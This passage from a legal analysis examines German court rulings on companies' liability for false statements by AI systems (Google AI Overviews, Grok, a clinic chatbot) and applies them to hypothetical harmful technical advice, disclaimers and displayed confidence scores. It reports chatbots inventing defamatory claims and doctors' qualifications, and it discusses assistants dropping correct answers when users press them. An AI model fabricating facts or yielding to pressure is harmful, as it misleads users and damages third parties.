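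Two earlier cases provide less evidence about warnings. In September 2025, a regional court in Frankfurt dismissed a surgeon's claim against Google over AI Overview. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court accepted in principle that a false overview could be unlawful under competition law, but found that this one wasn't false. In the same month, a court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI. Heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported that xAI's chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that Campact, a campaigning organisation, lived on taxpayers' money. The claim had appeared on X under Grok's own account, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*.

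| Court | Complaint | Result | Role of warnings or links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | False medical information in an AI Overview | Claim dismissed because the overview wasn't false | – |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | False claim by Grok about an organisation's funding | Interim injunction against xAI | – |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Chatbot invented doctors' qualifications | Injunction against the company; appeal allowed | Court rejected the argument that users know AI makes mistakes |
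| Munich, 28 May 2026 | AI Overview accused a publisher of fraud | Interim injunction against Google; Google announced an appeal | Links were no defence; the court noted the lack of any warning |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | AI texts recommended imitations of branded perfumes | Claim rejected | Links helped to show that Google was summarising others |

Vetrugno sees the decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich as converging on the same result, although they rest on different laws. They do converge on the general principle that a company can be liable for what its AI generates. But Vetrugno's July 2026 article doesn't discuss the Berlin decision, which makes the convergence look stronger than it is.

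### From damaged reputations to deleted databases

These cases concern reputations, advertising and trademarks. An administrator who loses a customer database, or a patient who takes the wrong dose, would bring a different kind of claim.

The reasoning about whether an answer counts as the company's own statement probably applies well to technical advice. Such advice usually has the features that counted against Google: it answers directly, has its own structure and recommends an action. If a hosting company's support assistant recommends `docker system prune -a --volumes -f`, the company would struggle to convince a court like the one in Hamm that the advice came from someone else.

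The administrator would probably have to prove different things from the claimants in Munich and Hamm. Those courts ordered companies to stop making certain statements, and the Munich court pointed out that such an order doesn't depend on fault. The only money the Hamm court awarded was €260 for the cost of a warning letter, plus interest. To get compensation for the lost data, the administrator would usually have to prove that the company was careless or broke a contract, that the advice caused the loss, and how large the loss was.

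The Hamm judgment gives some idea of how a court might judge carelessness. The judges concluded that Aesthetify would have lost even if it were liable only for failing to take proper care. They reasoned that patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and that the company should have expected that the chatbot might invent an answer and could easily have prevented the error. They added that health care calls for especially strict standards.

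A hosting company can likewise expect customers to ask how to free disk space, and it can know that deletion commands behave differently across Docker versions. It could easily add a rule that makes its assistant ask for the version before suggesting `--volumes`. A company that left out such a rule would be in a worse legal position than one whose assistant made a mistake about an obscure setting nobody had asked about before.

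Warnings should matter more in a claim about technical advice than they did in Munich. The publisher was harmed because other people believed the overview, so a warning to them would not have let the publisher protect itself. The administrator reads the answer and decides whether to run the command. If the assistant writes, "Older versions of Docker also delete named volumes, so check your version first," and the administrator runs the command without checking, the company can argue that the administrator knew about the danger and caused at least part of the loss.

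The argument that a warning reduces liability is much weaker for a standing disclaimer, because the disclaimer doesn't name the danger. It is also weaker when the user can't reasonably check the answer. A patient warned that a dose could be wrong may have no way to verify it at home and can do little except call a pharmacist, so the warning should at least advise that.

The Munich court expects Google to be able to compare an overview with its sources. That comparison would catch an invented accusation, but it would miss advice that accurately repeats documentation for the wrong version of Docker. In court, a link to that documentation would show that the company hadn't made the information up, but not that the advice suited the user's server.

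Liability may also depend on how the user asked. The Hamm court left open whether a company is liable for false answers that a user provokes with a leading question, because the questions in that case were neutral. This could matter for assistants that abandon correct answers under pressure. If an administrator insists that the command never touches named volumes and the assistant agrees, the company may argue that the administrator caused the error. A court might respond that the company knew how easily users can pressure its assistant into agreeing with them.

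### Excluding liability in the terms of service

None of the German decisions settles whether a company can exclude its liability by contract. The publisher in Munich complained about what Google had told other people, so terms those people had accepted couldn't have taken away the publisher's rights. A consumer association brought the Hamm case, and it wasn't a customer of Aesthetify either.

The administrator, by contrast, probably accepted the assistant's terms when signing up. Those terms may make users responsible for the assistant's actions, as Copilot's terms did. Whether such a clause is enforceable depends on the country, whether the user is a consumer or a business, and the kind of damage. A court may accept the clause for a company's lost working time but reject it when somebody is injured.

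Even a valid clause would protect the company only against people who agreed to it. If the deleted database belonged to a clinic, the clinic's patients could also be harmed, and they never accepted the assistant's terms. The same is true of a passenger in a car whose owner followed bad advice about its brakes.

A clause can also conflict with how the company presents its product, as Copilot's "entertainment" line did. The courts in Munich and Hamm both found a company's defence inconsistent with its reasons for offering the product. A judge interpreting an exclusion clause might take a similar view of a company that advertises reliable help but denies any reliability in its terms.

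The German decisions also don't apply product liability law, under which someone harmed by a product may be able to claim that it was defective. They don't bind courts in other countries, which may give a disclaimer more weight. A company that sells the same assistant worldwide therefore can't assume that a notice that helps it in one country will help it everywhere.

### Whether showing doubt creates evidence against the company

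Some companies may hesitate to display an assistant's uncertainty because they fear it will be used against them. If the assistant displays "Confidence: 30%" under a deletion command and an administrator who runs it loses a database, the administrator's lawyer can ask why the company offered a command that its own system rated as probably wrong.

There is some basis for the concern that a safety measure can become evidence against the company that introduced it. After the consumer association complained, Aesthetify told its chatbot to answer neutrally when anyone asked about specialist titles, and added a filter that blocked the word for "specialist". The Hamm court used these changes as evidence that the company controlled the chatbot and could easily have prevented the error from the start.

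But the company would have gained little by leaving the chatbot as it was. The false answers were already unlawful, and further ones would have made its position worse. Companies create evidence whether or not they act on a known problem. In Munich, Google's failure to compare the overview with its sources, even after the publisher complained, counted against it.

The company's total liability depends on how many users suffer a loss and how strong their claims are. Suppose a share *h* of the users who receive a wrong answer act on it and suffer a loss, and a share *q* of those who suffer a loss win compensation. If the average award stays the same, showing doubt raises total liability only when *q* rises by a larger factor than *h* falls.

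The experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which a first-person hedge lowered the share of decisions that followed a wrong answer from 56.4% to 48.0%, gives a rough figure for *h*. For the hedge to increase the company's liability, the share of harmed users who win would have to rise by more than 17.5% (56.4/48.0 = 1.175). If a specific warning stopped half of the users from following a wrong answer, that share would have to more than double.

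Those figures come from medical questions on which nobody acted, so they show only how the calculation works. It also seems more likely that *q* would fall, because a user who ignored a clear warning has a weaker claim than one who had no warning. If the company only needs to avoid an injunction like the one in Munich, evidence of what it knew makes little difference, because the court can issue the order without finding the company at fault.

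A company probably faces more legal risk if its assistant hides a low confidence score than if it displays the score. Many systems can calculate a confidence score for every answer, and a company may keep those scores in its records. If the records show that the system gave a deletion command a score of 30% but the administrator saw a confident answer, the company had information about the danger that the administrator lacked. Displaying the score would have given the administrator the same information. A company could avoid calculating scores, but it would then have to explain why it didn't try to find out which answers were likely to be wrong.

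The fear of showing uncertainty is most justified when the assistant expresses serious doubt and still recommends something dangerous. A low confidence score beside `--volumes` shows that the company could have withheld that option, and a lawyer would be right to ask why it didn't. Leaving out the option would make the command safer, which hiding the score would not do.
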